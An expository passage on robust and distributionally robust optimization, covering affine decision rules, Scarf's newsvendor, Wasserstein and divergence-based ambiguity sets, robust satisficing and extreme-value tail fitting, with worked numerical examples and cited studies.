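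Affine rules can need many coefficients. *Robust Optimization for Green Ammonia Production* (2026) uses them to adjust a plant's flows to errors in solar and wind forecasts. Over 24 hours, a rule that responds to every error would need 1,152 response coefficients for each flow. The paper lets each flow respond only to errors in the same hour, which reduces the number to 48. More flexible rules, such as the quadratic ones in *Interwoven SDP in Primal-Dual Proximal Splitting Methods for Adjustable Robust Convex Optimisation* (2026), lead to semidefinite programs, which are harder to solve at scale.

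Bertsimas and Goyal's *On the Power and Limitations of Affine Policies in Two-Stage Adaptive Optimization* (2012) shows that affine rules are optimal when the uncertainty set is a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any dimension. For other sets, the worst-case cost of the best affine rule can be nearly √m times that of the best rule of any kind, where m is the number of constraints.

Adjustable plans also have a weakness that *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* calls brittleness. Their decisions depend on the errors, so an error outside the set can make a decision violate even a simple limit, such as being nonnegative. Suppose the producer splits each period's power between two uses by the rule "one unit to the first use and 1 + u_i to the second". The worst-case total is still three. But if the supply falls by 1.5 units, which is outside the set, the rule assigns −0.5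 units to the second use. The fixed plan would also run short of power, but it would never assign a negative amount.

### Cheaper protection from ties and data

A robust plan can sometimes be improved for ordinary conditions without making its worst case worse. A worst-case problem often has several optimal plans, and a solver returns one of them without regard to how it performs in other scenarios. If two plans both lose 10 in the worst case, but one loses 2 on a normal day and the other loses 6, choosing the second adds a loss of 4 on normal days with no better worst case. Iancu and Trichakis, in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014), select *Pareto-robust* solutions, meaning that no other plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. For linear problems, they find these by solving a second problem that keeps the worst-case value and improves performance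 at a point inside the uncertainty set. This avoids unnecessary losses, but it cannot reduce losses shared by every plan with the same worst case.

Fitting the uncertainty set to data can reduce the price of robustness if the original set was too large. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* addresses the problem that models usually treat the ranges of the coefficients and Γ as known. A planner could also skip the set and require the plan to work for a large sample of past or simulated errors. By a formula that Bertsimas and colleagues quote, this approach needs about 213,000 samples for 200 uncertain coefficients, a 1% violation limit and 99% confidence. Later work improved the formula, but the required sample size still grows in proportion to the number of coefficients. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that produced the samples.

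### Cost against impact

Bienstock and Sisson (2026), in *De-risking solutions to optimization problems*, start from the nominal plan and ask whether a small increase in cost would greatly reduce its exposure to risk. They measure this exposure with an impact function Φ, such as the largest constraint violation that data errors could cause, and minimize cost plus a multiple of Φ. The planner does not have to set a risk limit in advance. Bienstock and Sisson consider this an advantage because a slightly too strict limit can make the problem infeasible or very slow to solve.

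Their method sets the multiple so that, with one choice of settings, the algorithm converges to either a plan that cuts the impact by at least 40% and raises the cost by at most 6%, or a proof that no plan can halve the impact for 1% more cost. In a small network that must carry 100 units, the worst loss of capacity on two links strands 45 units under the nominal plan. A plan that costs 1.8% more reduces this to 35, and the method proves that no plan within 1% of the nominal cost could reduce it to 31.5.

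Bienstock and Sisson also tested it on a shipping problem with more than 400,000 variables. In the nominal plan, the ten heaviest shipments carried about 45% of the total weight, so a single disruption could do a lot of harm. The adjusted plan lowered this share to about 27% but cost 8.3% more. Part of this difference may be unrelated to risk, because the nominal cost comes from a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractional vehicles, while the adjusted cost comes from a version that doesn't.

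In another test, on a problem with 17 variables and 209 constraints, the results were closer to what one would hope for after PILOT4. A 1% error in a single coefficient could violate a constraint by as much as 57.5% of its right-hand side. A solution that cost 1.08% more reduced the worst such violation to 4.2%. But the algorithm looked for the worst error in only one coefficient at a time, so the 4.2% does not cover small errors in many coefficients that add up.

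On two large power grid models, the same approach reduced heat loss on the most heavily loaded lines by 40% to 57% and raised generation costs by 0.6% to 1.4%. Bienstock and Sisson calculated these figures with the linear approximation of power flow that electricity markets use. When they applied the adjustments to the more accurate nonlinear equations, heat loss fell by only 21% to 36%.

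## Distributionally robust optimization over ambiguity sets

The bounds that justify a small budget of uncertainty assume independent errors with known ranges. A planner with past observations can instead identify the probability distributions compatible with them and choose the decision x that minimizes the largest expected loss 𝔼_P[ℓ(x, Z)] over these distributions P, as in the levee example.

Kuhn and colleagues call the search for the worst distribution nature's subproblem. Its variables are the probabilities that make up the distribution. The expected loss is linear in these probabilities, and in the simplest cases so are the conditions that define the ambiguity set 𝒫. The subproblem is then a linear program with few constraints, so its dual has few variables even when the subproblem has infinitely many. Planners mostly define 𝒫 by moments, by a φ-divergence or by the Wasserstein distance,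 and the choice determines the form of the worst distribution.

### Scarf's newsvendor and moment sets

A moment set contains every distribution with certain moments, usually a given mean and variance. Scarf's newsvendor buys q units at cost c, sells them at price p and throws away the rest. Suppose the seller knows only that demand D has mean μ = 100 and standard deviation σ = 30. The expected profit is

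$$p\,\big(\mu - \mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,\,0)]\big) - cq$$

The only unknown term is the expected shortage. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates Scarf's bound on it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D-q,\,0)] \;\le\; \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}-(q-\mu)\Big)$$

Duality explains this. The dual problem is to find a parabola in D that never falls below the shortage and has the lowest possible expected value. A parabola's expected value depends only on the mean and variance of D, so it is the same for every distribution in the set. For an order of 140, the best parabola is (D−90)²/200. It is never negative, and it exceeds D−140 by (D−190)²/200, so it never falls below the shortage. Its expected value is (30² + 10²)/200 = 5, so the expected shortage cannot exceed 5 units. One distribution reaches this limit, with a 90% probability of a demand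 of 90 and a 10% probability of 190, the two points where the parabola touches the shortage.

Putting the bound into the profit and setting the derivative to zero gives Scarf's order:

$$q^* = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p-c}{c}}-\sqrt{\frac{c}{p-c}}\right)$$

A seller who instead trusts a normal distribution orders the quantity that demand exceeds with probability c/p. The table compares the two rules at a price of 10. The last column uses the worst-case distribution for each row's order.

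| Unit cost | Rule | Order | Expected profit, normal demand | Expected profit, worst demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Normal | 138 | 847 | 810 |
| 1.00 | Scarf | 140 | 847 | 810 |
| 0.10 | Normal | 170 | 982 | 952 |
| 0.10 | Scarf | 248 | 975 | 960 |

At a unit cost of 1, the two orders are nearly the same, so using Scarf's order instead of the one based on normal demand sacrifices almost no profit. At a unit cost of 0.10, Scarf's order is 46% larger. It earns 0.7% less profit if demand is normal and 0.8% more in the worst case. Both percentages are small because the 78 extra units cost only 7.80 in total. If unsold goods were also expensive to store, the seller would have to include that cost, and the order would be smaller.

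The worst distribution for the order of 248 is a demand of about 97 with probability 99% and about 398 with probability 1%. Nobody would offer this as a forecast, and *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (2018) points out that the worst distribution can change with the order. The order itself is less strange. It is what a seller would choose who believed that demand exceeds 248 with probability 1%, whereas a normal distribution puts this probability at about four in ten million. Applying the same reasoning to every ratio of cost to price gives a single implied demand distribution:

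$$P(D > q) = \frac12\left(1-\frac{q-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+(q-\mu)^2}}\right) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{4(q-\mu)^2} \quad \text{for large } q$$

Scarf's rule amounts to planning for demand whose upper tail follows a power law, as fire sizes do in the forest model. This is sensible for a new product but wasteful for a staple with a long, steady sales record.

The rule treats these two products the same if their means and variances match. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, object that moment sets do not converge to the true distribution as data accumulate. Even with data from a million seasons, the seller would still be preparing for a demand of 97 or 398.

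With few data, the mean and variance are themselves uncertain. *A note on compact and σ-compact subsets of probability measures* (2023) proves that Scarf's rule remains optimal when the seller knows only an interval for the mean and an upper limit on the variance. Worst-case profit rises with the mean and falls with the standard deviation, so the seller uses the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation. At a unit cost of 1, knowing only that the mean lies between 90 and 110 lowers the order from 140 to 130, which partly offsets the increase due to caution about the tail.

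### Reweighting the observations

A planner with N observations can build the ambiguity set around the data. The reference distribution gives each observation a probability of 1/N, and a *φ-divergence* measures how far other probabilities q₁, …, q_N depart from it:

$$D_\phi = \frac1N\sum_i \phi(Nq_i)$$

Here φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so an observation that keeps its original probability adds nothing to the divergence. Common choices are φ(t) = t log t, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and φ(t) = (t−1)², which gives the χ²-divergence. The ambiguity set contains all distributions whose divergence is at most ρ.

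The worst distribution keeps the observed outcomes and shifts probability towards the bad ones. For the χ²-divergence, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives the result directly, as long as no probability would have to become negative:

$$\max_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] = \text{average observed loss} + \sqrt{\rho}\,\times\,\text{standard deviation of the observed losses}$$

Suppose the town with the levee decision has a 100-year record with five floods. Without the levee, its yearly loss averages 5 with a standard deviation of 21.8. With ρ = 0.05, the worst flood probability is 9.9%, and the town doesn't build. With ρ = 0.06 it is 10.3%, and the town builds. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no such simple formula, but its dual has a single variable λ:

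$$\min_{\lambda>0}\;\Big\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\log \frac1N\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big\}$$

Its worst distribution gives each observation a probability proportional to exp(ℓ_i/λ), so the largest losses gain the most.

The worst-case form of CVaR also belongs to this family, with a φ that is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond. The worst distribution maximizes Σq_iℓ_i, with each q_i between 0 and 1/(αN) and the q_i adding up to 1. Attaching a multiplier η to the sum constraint changes the objective to η + Σq_i(ℓ_i − η), which is largest when every loss above η gets weight 1/(αN) and every loss below η gets none. Minimizing this maximum over η gives Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR, applied to the data.

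Reweighting cannot add an outcome that the data lack. If the town's record consists of 30 dry years, every distribution in these sets has a flood probability of zero, however large ρ is. The town would need a reference distribution that allows for floods, perhaps a curve fitted to river levels.

### Moving the observations

The *Wasserstein distance* allows for unseen outcomes because it measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Each way of moving the probability has a total, found by multiplying each piece of probability by the distance it travels and adding up the products. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest such total.

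Suppose the river reached 5 metres in six of the 30 dry years, and the town floods at 6 metres. Moving 5% of the probability from 5 to 6 metres gives a distribution at a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 metres from the original, so a ball with that radius includes a distribution with a 5% flood probability. Once the radius exceeds 0.1 metres, the worst-case flood probability exceeds 10% and the town builds the levee.

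Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, quote the dual that Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn derived for a ball of radius r around observations ẑ₁, …, ẑ_N:

$$\min_{k\ge 0}\;\Big\{kr+\frac1N\sum_i\sup_z\big[\ell(x,z)-k\,\|z-\hat z_i\|\big]\Big\}$$

The variable k is a price per unit of distance. Suppose that moving an outcome by one unit never raises the loss by more than L(x). At a price of k = L(x), no move is worth its cost, so each supremum equals the observed loss. This gives a simple bound:

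$$\max_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)] \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i\ell(x,\hat z_i)\;+\;r\,L(x)$$

For linear losses and absolute errors, the two sides are equal if the outcomes have no upper or lower limits. The planner then minimizes the average observed loss plus a penalty equal to the radius times the decision's sensitivity to the data. Statisticians use this kind of penalty, called regularization, to reduce overfitting. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, consider a regression with coefficients x, absolute prediction errors and uncertain features. The penalty is r‖x‖₂, the radius times the length of the coefficient vector, so robustness shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

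If x holds the fractions of a portfolio invested in each stock, ‖x‖₂ is 1 for a single stock and 0.1 for an equal split among 100 stocks. A radius of 0.05 subtracts 5 percentage points from the single stock's average return, but only 0.5 from the equal split's. With a large enough radius, the equal split ranks highest regardless of the individual stocks' returns in the data.

The penalty does not always affect the decision. For the newsvendor, losing one unit of demand costs at most the price, however many units the seller has ordered. At a price of 10 and a radius of 5 units, the guaranteed profit is 50 below the average in the data for every reasonable order, so the seller places the same order as before with a less optimistic profit estimate. Scarf's rule, applied to the same cheap product, raised the order from 170 to 248. This Wasserstein ball would therefore not lead a planner worried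 about rare demand surges to order more.

For the CVaR of a loss, the same argument gives a penalty of at most rL(x)/α, because the worst distribution can concentrate all its changes on the worst fraction α of cases. At α = 5%, this bound is 20 times the penalty on the average loss, so an error in the distribution that is too small to matter for the average can matter a lot for the tail.

### Choosing the radius

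Suppose a ball contains the true distribution with probability 95% over the random draw of the data. Whenever it does, the maximization includes the true distribution, so the chosen decision's true expected loss cannot exceed the computed worst-case value. This finite-sample guarantee limits the optimizer's curse, since the true expected loss exceeds the worst-case value in at most 5% of samples.

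The size of such a ball follows from a 2015 theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin, which Long and colleagues quote. For m uncertain quantities and a radius of at most 1,

$$P\big(\text{Wasserstein distance to the truth} > r\big)\;\le\;c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,N\,r^{\max(m,2)}\big)$$

Halving the radius takes four times as many observations with one or two uncertain quantities, and 1,024 times as many with ten. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the unknown distribution. The theorem in this form also requires tails that fall off faster than exponentially, which excludes power-law losses like those in the forest model. Long and colleagues add that the bound is usually loose and that planners seldom use it to set the radius.

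For a single optimization problem, planners can avoid the dependence on m by requiring only that the set's worst-case value be high enough, not that the set contain the true distribution. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) explains that this guarantee has to hold for all decisions at once, because the optimized decision depends on the same sample as the set. If it held only for each decision separately, the optimizer could pick a decision for which the sample happens to be misleading.

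Planners usually choose the radius by cross-validation. The planner sets aside part of the data, solves the problem with several radii using the rest, and measures each solution's loss on the part set aside. The planner repeats this with different parts and keeps the radius with the lowest average loss. This method needs no unknown constants, but it doesn't guarantee that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution. It also works poorly for tails. If the planner splits a year of weekly data (52 observations) into five parts, the worst 5% of each part is about half an observation.

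The best radius also depends on what the planner wants to improve. In simulations of feedback controllers, *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tried radii from 0.0001 to 10,000 and averaged costs over 200 trials. The average cost first fell as the radius grew, then rose again for several controllers that had become too cautious. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) instead advises making the radius as large as possible. Its 20 test runs, with 20 observations each, measured how often a solution met its constraint on new data. Extra caution tends to raise that frequency, even when it worsens the objective value.

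### Robust satisficing

Few managers could name a suitable Wasserstein radius, but many could say how much extra cost they would accept. *Robust satisficing*, the method that Long and colleagues introduced, starts from that number. The planner sets a target cost τ, and the method finds the decision whose expected cost exceeds the target by as little as possible relative to the error in the distribution:

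$$\min_{x,\,k\ge0}\;k \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]-\tau\;\le\;k\,\Delta(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every distribution }P$$

Here P̂ is the reference distribution and Δ is a distance measure, usually Wasserstein. There is no ambiguity set, so the constraint applies to every distribution, however far it is from the data.

Suppose plan A has an expected cost of 100 on the past data, which can rise by 8 for each unit of distance from that data, while plan B costs 104 and can rise by 3. A manager who accepts a cost of up to 105 on the past data would choose plan B, because both plans qualify and B's cost can rise more slowly. With a limit of 103, only plan A qualifies. A planner using a Wasserstein ball would choose B if the radius exceeded 0.8, and would have to decide whether the data could be that wrong.

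Long and colleagues compared robust satisficing with optimization over a Wasserstein ball on a stocking problem with 20 stores. The planner allocates stock before seeing demand, then ships goods between stores or buys emergency stock at three times the normal price. Each plan was based on only five past demand records and tested on 10,000 simulated ones. Compared with optimizing directly on the five records, which did poorly, both robust methods lowered the average cost, and they lowered the cost at the 90th and 95th percentiles even more. With so little data, the price of robustness was therefore negative. Robust satisficing did better than the Wasserstein ball on all these measures.

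In a portfolio problem with a limit on CVaR, the portfolio optimized on past returns exceeded the limit on new data, even with 300 observations. Robust satisficing again gave better combinations of return and CVaR in most settings, though the two methods performed about equally with 300 observations and a loose limit. Long and colleagues say that the Wasserstein ball may work better on other problems.

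Part of the advantage is that the target is easy to set. When Long and colleagues widened the range of demands allowed in the stocking model from 0–40 to as much as 0–400, the range of good radii changed greatly, but the range of good targets hardly changed. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' regression with two coefficients, settings up to 15% away from the best one raised the mean squared error to as much as 0.30 for the Wasserstein ball but only to 0.125 for robust satisficing.

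The two methods had nearly the same lowest error in that regression, and Li and colleagues prove that every target corresponds to a radius that gives the same coefficients. Robust satisficing therefore reached no better solution there, but it was easier to tune. The test also suited both methods, because the robust penalty shrinks coefficients and the true coefficients shrank by 10%, from 2 and −1 in the data to 1.8 and −0.9 in the evaluation. A change in the opposite direction could have made the robust methods look worse than ordinary regression.

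The target also limits how much robustness can raise the expected cost. Suppose the planner accepts a cost 5% above the lowest average cost in the data (ε = 5%). Li and colleagues show that, for light-tailed data and losses of limited sensitivity, the true expected cost ends up at most 5% above the best possible as the data accumulate. To remove this gap in the long run, they reduce ε as the number of observations N grows, at the rate N^(−1/m) when the number of uncertain quantities m is above 2, and N^(−1/2) otherwise. With 1,000 observations, this gives a tolerance of 3% for two uncertain quantities and 50% for ten, so the planner's own target is more useful than the formula in larger problems.

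*The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (Sim, Tang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to uncertain quantities that the planner can partly predict from other data. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures how far a decision exceeds its target relative to the error in the forecast. If the target is loose enough for some decision to meet it throughout the uncertainty set, the fragility k is zero.

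### Making the protection less conservative

One way to soften the worst case is to mix it with the data. Tsang and Shehadeh minimize

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)]+\theta\,\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$$

where θ runs from 0, which trusts the data, to 1, which is the full worst case. They prove that under mild conditions some θ makes the estimated optimal cost right on average, so the optimism of the first term exactly offsets the pessimism of the second. The proof does not tell the planner which θ this is, since it depends on the true distribution. But the approach works with any ambiguity set, and it lets even moment-based methods converge to the true optimum if θ shrinks as data accumulate.

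*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) instead proposes minimizing worst-case regret, here the extra cost compared with a decision maker who knew the true distribution. If the town believes that the flood probability lies between 2% and 12%, the standard objective favours building the levee. But going without costs at most 2 more than building (12 against 10), while building costs 8 more than going without if the probability is 2%. Minimizing the worst regret therefore favours going without. A town that could not survive a flood should still use the standard objective or CVaR.

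Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep the worst-case objective and change the shape of the Wasserstein ball. An ordinary ball limits only the total movement of probability, so in the worst case all of that movement can occur in the region where the decision is most vulnerable. Papagoudis and Boskos divide the outcomes into regions and limit the movement from each one separately.

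Papagoudis and Boskos tested this by placing two fire stations, each responsible for part of a long, narrow city. In each of 100 trials, the planner saw the locations of 100 incidents. The ordinary ball had a radius of 0.319, and the three regional limits were 0.1, 0.195 and 0.109. The new sets gave a lower true expected cost in 93% of trials for one station and 68% for the other. To make the comparison fair, they chose the limits so that both kinds of set would contain the true distribution about 70% of the time. They had to assume that incidents followed a mix of three known distributions, with weights close to one third each. There is still no finite-sample guarantee that does not rely on such knowledge.

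Planners with several sources of evidence can also shrink the ambiguity set by combining them. A small hospital, for example, might have a few local patient records and many from a larger hospital whose patients differ somewhat. In *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026) build a set for each source and keep only the distributions that belong to all of them. Planners can match the type of set to the flaw in the source, using a Wasserstein ball for a population that differs from the target and a set that allows for outliers where some records are corrupt.

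Exact methods for Wasserstein balls are computationally difficult because they consider every combination of one observation per source, or a million combinations for three sources with 100 observations each. Şen and colleagues use affine rules, as in adjustable robust optimization, to get an approximation whose size grows only with the total number of observations. When they trained a classifier on noisy averages and histograms, their method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable result compared with using a single set.

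The overlap contains the true distribution only if every set does. If each set misses it 5% of the time, the guaranteed coverage falls to 90% with two sources and 50% with ten. The planner can prevent this by enlarging the individual sets, but that loses some of the gain from intersecting them.

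## What the guarantees cover and how they fail

A robust plan can come with a limit on the loss for every possibility inside its set, a probability that the truth lies inside the set, and a limit on the damage if it lies outside. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often merge them into one "guarantee".

The planner minimized the largest cost over the set, so the cost under any member of the set cannot exceed that minimized value, even if the planner chose the set badly. Actual costs are often lower, because the worst distributions usually consist of a few extreme points, as Tsang and Shehadeh point out.

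The probability that the truth lies inside comes from statistics. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, use the estimation of a mean as an example. If N independent observations come from the same distribution as future ones, and the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

$$P(|\text{sample average} - \text{true mean}| > r) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{N r^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

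With 100 seasons of data and σ = 30, a seller can be 95% confident that mean demand lies within 8.1 units of the observed average. This holds only if the data are independent, the tails and σ are as assumed, and the distribution does not change. Solving the optimization problem does not test these assumptions. The bounds for budget and ellipsoidal sets also rest on assumptions about the errors, and *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that such bounds are harder to obtain for problems more general than linear ones.

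Neither claim limits the loss outside the set. In the 5% of cases that a 95% guarantee leaves out, the loss could be slightly above the guaranteed value or a thousand times as large. Kurtz and van Parys note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires probability assessments at three levels, and that NASA encourages a full curve showing how likely each level of loss is to be exceeded. A guarantee at one confidence level gives only one point on that curve.

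### An event missing from the data

Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year. The probability that ten years of data contain no flood is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For a century of data, the probability is 37%, and it falls below 5% only with 299 years of records.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution P from the observed frequencies P̂ is

$$\sum_z P(z)\,\log\frac{P(z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

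If ten years of data contain no flood, the flood term in the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the data is 0.01·log(0.01/0), which is infinite. The true distribution then lies outside a Kullback-Leibler ball of any finite radius around the data. Ten years of data include a flood at most 10% of the time, so the ball contains the true distribution no more often than that, and no radius gives 95% confidence.

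The error can reverse the decision. If a flood costs 2,000 and a levee costs 10 a year, the true expected loss without a levee is 20 a year, so the town should build one. But in 90% of possible records, the worst expected loss in the ball is zero, so the town builds nothing. The bound still holds within the ball, because every distribution in it has an expected loss of zero.

Swapping P and P̂ in the formula allows for unseen floods, provided that the planner lists floods as possible. But even if the flood probability were 26%, ten dry years in a row would still occur 5% of the time, so a planner who wants 95% confidence has to allow for an expected loss of about 518 a year. To narrow the range of plausible flood probabilities, the town needs information from outside its own record, such as physical models or the records of similar rivers.

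Distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius r can assign probability up to r/D to an unseen outcome at distance D from all the data. The effect on the worst-case expected loss depends on how fast the loss grows with D. If the loss is proportional to D, remote outcomes add an amount proportional to r. If it grows as D², they add an amount proportional to rD, which grows without bound as D increases.

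Kurtz and van Parys show the consequence for a delivery hub placed to minimize the average squared distance to its customers. For a small radius r, the worst-case average for even the best location is at least rR/2, where R is the radius of the smallest circle around the service area. With r = 1 km, this bound is 50 km² for R = 100 km and 500 km² for R = 1,000 km. If the area is unbounded, the worst-case average is infinite for every location and every positive r, so it can't be used to choose between locations. Robust satisficing fails too, because no finite rate of increase satisfies its constraint.

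Worst-case regret stays finite here, but when the area is unbounded, minimizing it gives the nominal location, so it adds no protection. In a bounded example, the location that minimized regret had a higher worst-case cost than the nominal location at every radius.

A planner can make the worst case finite again by using squared distance to define the ball. The ball then allows an outcome at distance D a probability of at most r²/D², where r is the ball's radius. For r = 1 and D = 100, that is 0.01%, compared with 1% under unsquared distance. The choice of distance therefore implies a judgement about how likely remote events are, and ten years of data can hardly test that judgement.

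### When the data do not support the radius

The formula for the sample average does not hold for a quantity with a power-law tail, because the exponential moments that its proof needs are infinite. Kurtz and van Parys describe more careful estimators that need only a finite moment of some order a between 1 and 2, with an error proportional to N^(−(a−1)/a). Halving the error takes four times as many observations for a = 2, eight times for a = 1.5 and 64 times for a = 1.2. In the forest model, the probability of exceeding s falls as s^(−3/2) over the range of fires. If it fell that way with no upper limit, only moments of order below 1.5 would be finite, and halving the error would take more than eight times as many observations. The planner also has to know a and a bound on the moment of order a, which both depend on the tail, where data are scarcest.

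Corrupt data create an error that more observations cannot remove. If a fraction ε of the records may be corrupt, the error bound includes a term proportional to σ√ε, regardless of sample size.

High dimension creates a similar problem for Wasserstein balls, because the radius they require shrinks very slowly as data accumulate. Neural network forecasts often have no useful radius. Kurtz and van Parys call these forecasts *wild*, because their typical error is small but the smallest error bound that anyone can prove is many times larger. A set large enough to cover the provable bound makes the plan useless, and no proof supports a smaller set based on the typical error.

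*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* avoids assumptions about tails by using held-out cases. It measures how far decisions missed their targets on these cases, scales each miss by the decision's fragility, and derives a bound for new cases. Such methods need new cases to resemble the held-out ones. They also need many held-out cases for high confidence, at least 999 for 99.9%, so they do not solve the problem of an event missing from the data.

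After a structural change, a longer record can do harm because it gives a more precise estimate of a distribution that no longer applies. Suppose that past demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 30, and a new competitor lowers the true mean to 85. With ten seasons of past data, the 95% interval runs from 74 to 126 and includes 85. With 100 seasons, it runs from 92 to 108 and excludes 85.

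### Disturbances that respond to the decision

The uncertainty sets so far do not depend on the plan. Under *decision-dependent uncertainty*, the set changes with the decision x:

$$\min_x \; \max_{z\in U(x)} \; \ell(x,z)$$

Suppose a town floods in 5% of years, each flood costs 100, and a low levee costing 2 a year stops four out of five floods. The levee reduces the expected annual cost from 5 to 2 + 1 = 3. But if people then build houses behind it and a flood that gets past it costs 400, the expected annual cost is 2 + 4 = 6. If we count only flood losses and the levee, the town would have been better off not building it. Data from before construction cannot show this, however many years they cover.

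Decision-dependent sets are also harder to compute with. The dual of the budgeted constraint contains the term Γp, where p is a variable. If Γ depends on x, the term becomes a product of two variables, and the problem is no longer linear.

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, discuss earlier work that found value at risk more robust than coherent measures such as CVaR when both were applied to the same financial position. In practice, once a regulator chooses a measure, banks look for positions that score well on it, so the two measures lead to different positions. Embrechts and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure.

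### Extending the data with a fitted tail

One partial remedy for the missing event is to use a reference distribution that extends beyond the data. Extreme value theory provides one. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent measurements approximately follows, after rescaling, the distribution

$$G(x) = \exp\!\left(-(1+\gamma x)^{-1/\gamma}\right)$$

The tail follows a power law if the shape parameter γ is positive, falls off roughly exponentially if γ is zero, and ends at a maximum value if γ is negative. Engineers fit this curve to annual maxima and use it to estimate, for instance, the level with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year.

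The fit of an extreme value distribution can be unreliable. In *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, Blanchet and Murthy (2016) drew 100 samples from a distribution with a shape parameter of 1/3 and estimated the shape from the maxima of blocks of 5, 10 or 15 samples. The estimates were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.72, respectively. Blanchet and Murthy therefore place an ambiguity set around the fitted distribution and look for the worst tail in it.

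A Kullback-Leibler ball, which is too restrictive around raw data, is too permissive here. However small its radius, a ball around a curve with a power-law tail contains distributions with an infinite mean, so the worst-case CVaR can be infinite. Blanchet and Murthy instead use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily:

$$D_\alpha(P,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha}\right]$$

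The worst-case tail then provably has shape parameter γα/(α−1). When α = 2, the shape parameter doubles, so the tail is heavier but stays in the same family.

One application of the method used 48 years of annual rainfall maxima from south-west England. The fitted curve gave 98.6 mm as the daily rainfall exceeded once in a century, plus or minus 17.7 mm at 95% confidence. With α = 2 and a radius of 0.05 estimated from the data, the robust estimate of that level was about 132 mm. Under the fitted curve, the probability of exceeding 132 mm is about 0.15% a year, so the robust method treats what the curve rates as a one-in-670-year rainfall as a one-in-100-year one.

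In a harder test, Blanchet and Murthy simulated 2,000 losses from a very heavy-tailed distribution with no values between 5 and 55. Losses from this distribution exceed about 584 with probability 0.1%. For most block sizes, the standard method's 95% interval lay far below this value, while the robust bound lay above it for every block size. The bound was conservative, especially for small blocks. Blanchet and Murthy also set α knowing that the losses have a finite mean, which a real planner might not know.

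The fitted curve must also give the event a nonzero probability. If the estimated γ is negative, the curve has a maximum, and no distribution in the ball exceeds it. The method works only for extremes of a measured quantity, so a curve fitted to rainfall gives no probability that a dam upstream will fail.

### Does robust design merely move the fragility?

A nominal optimum can fail just beyond its assumptions because the optimizer left no margin there. A robust optimizer ignores everything outside its uncertainty set, so it will accept a large exposure there if that improves the worst case inside the set. By this argument, robust design only moves the point of failure from the forecast to the edge of the set.

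Embrechts and colleagues give an example that comes close to proving this. Their investor must take on a certain amount of risk and minimizes the 99% value at risk. The best position concentrates large losses in the worst 1% of cases, where the measure does not count them. If the risk factor has an exponential distribution with rate 1, as the investor assumes, the value at risk is 0.772. If the true rate is 0.999, which is 0.1% lower, the value at risk is 4.610, the same as without any optimization.

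Embrechts and colleagues then minimized the worst value at risk over all models in which the risk factor differs from the assumed one by at most ε. In the simple setting they could solve, the loss still jumps from a low constant to its maximum, but the jump lies ε further out. If the original threshold is 5 and ε is 0.1, an error of 0.1 leaves the value at risk unchanged, but an error of 0.11 can raise it to the maximum loss. They describe this result as exploratory, but it is what one would expect from the argument.

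Their CVaR results count against the general claim. When the investor minimized CVaR for the worst 2.5% of cases, the result stayed between 1.146 and 1.152 for true rates from 0.1 to 1.5, compared with 4.689 for the unoptimized position at the assumed rate. The investor had again optimized for a single model, but CVaR depends on the size of tail losses, so concentrating large losses in the tail brought no advantage. Embrechts and colleagues add that CVaR can be as problematic as value at risk when losses may have an infinite mean.

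Optimization therefore creates a cliff when the objective ignores large losses, and the cliff does the most harm when a small extra error causes a large extra loss. The haulier's overload grows gradually as the errors move further outside the set, whereas a fire that crosses a firebreak burns a whole new patch. Feedback loops obey a conservation law for sensitivity, Bode's integral, but optimization in general has no comparable law.

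### Protection beyond the edge of the set

Widening the set extends the guarantee to larger errors, which works well if outcomes have natural limits. In Kurtz and van Parys's bounded example, the robust hub reaches the centre of the service area when the set's radius is 0.25 and stays there for every larger radius. Without such limits, a wider set can make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

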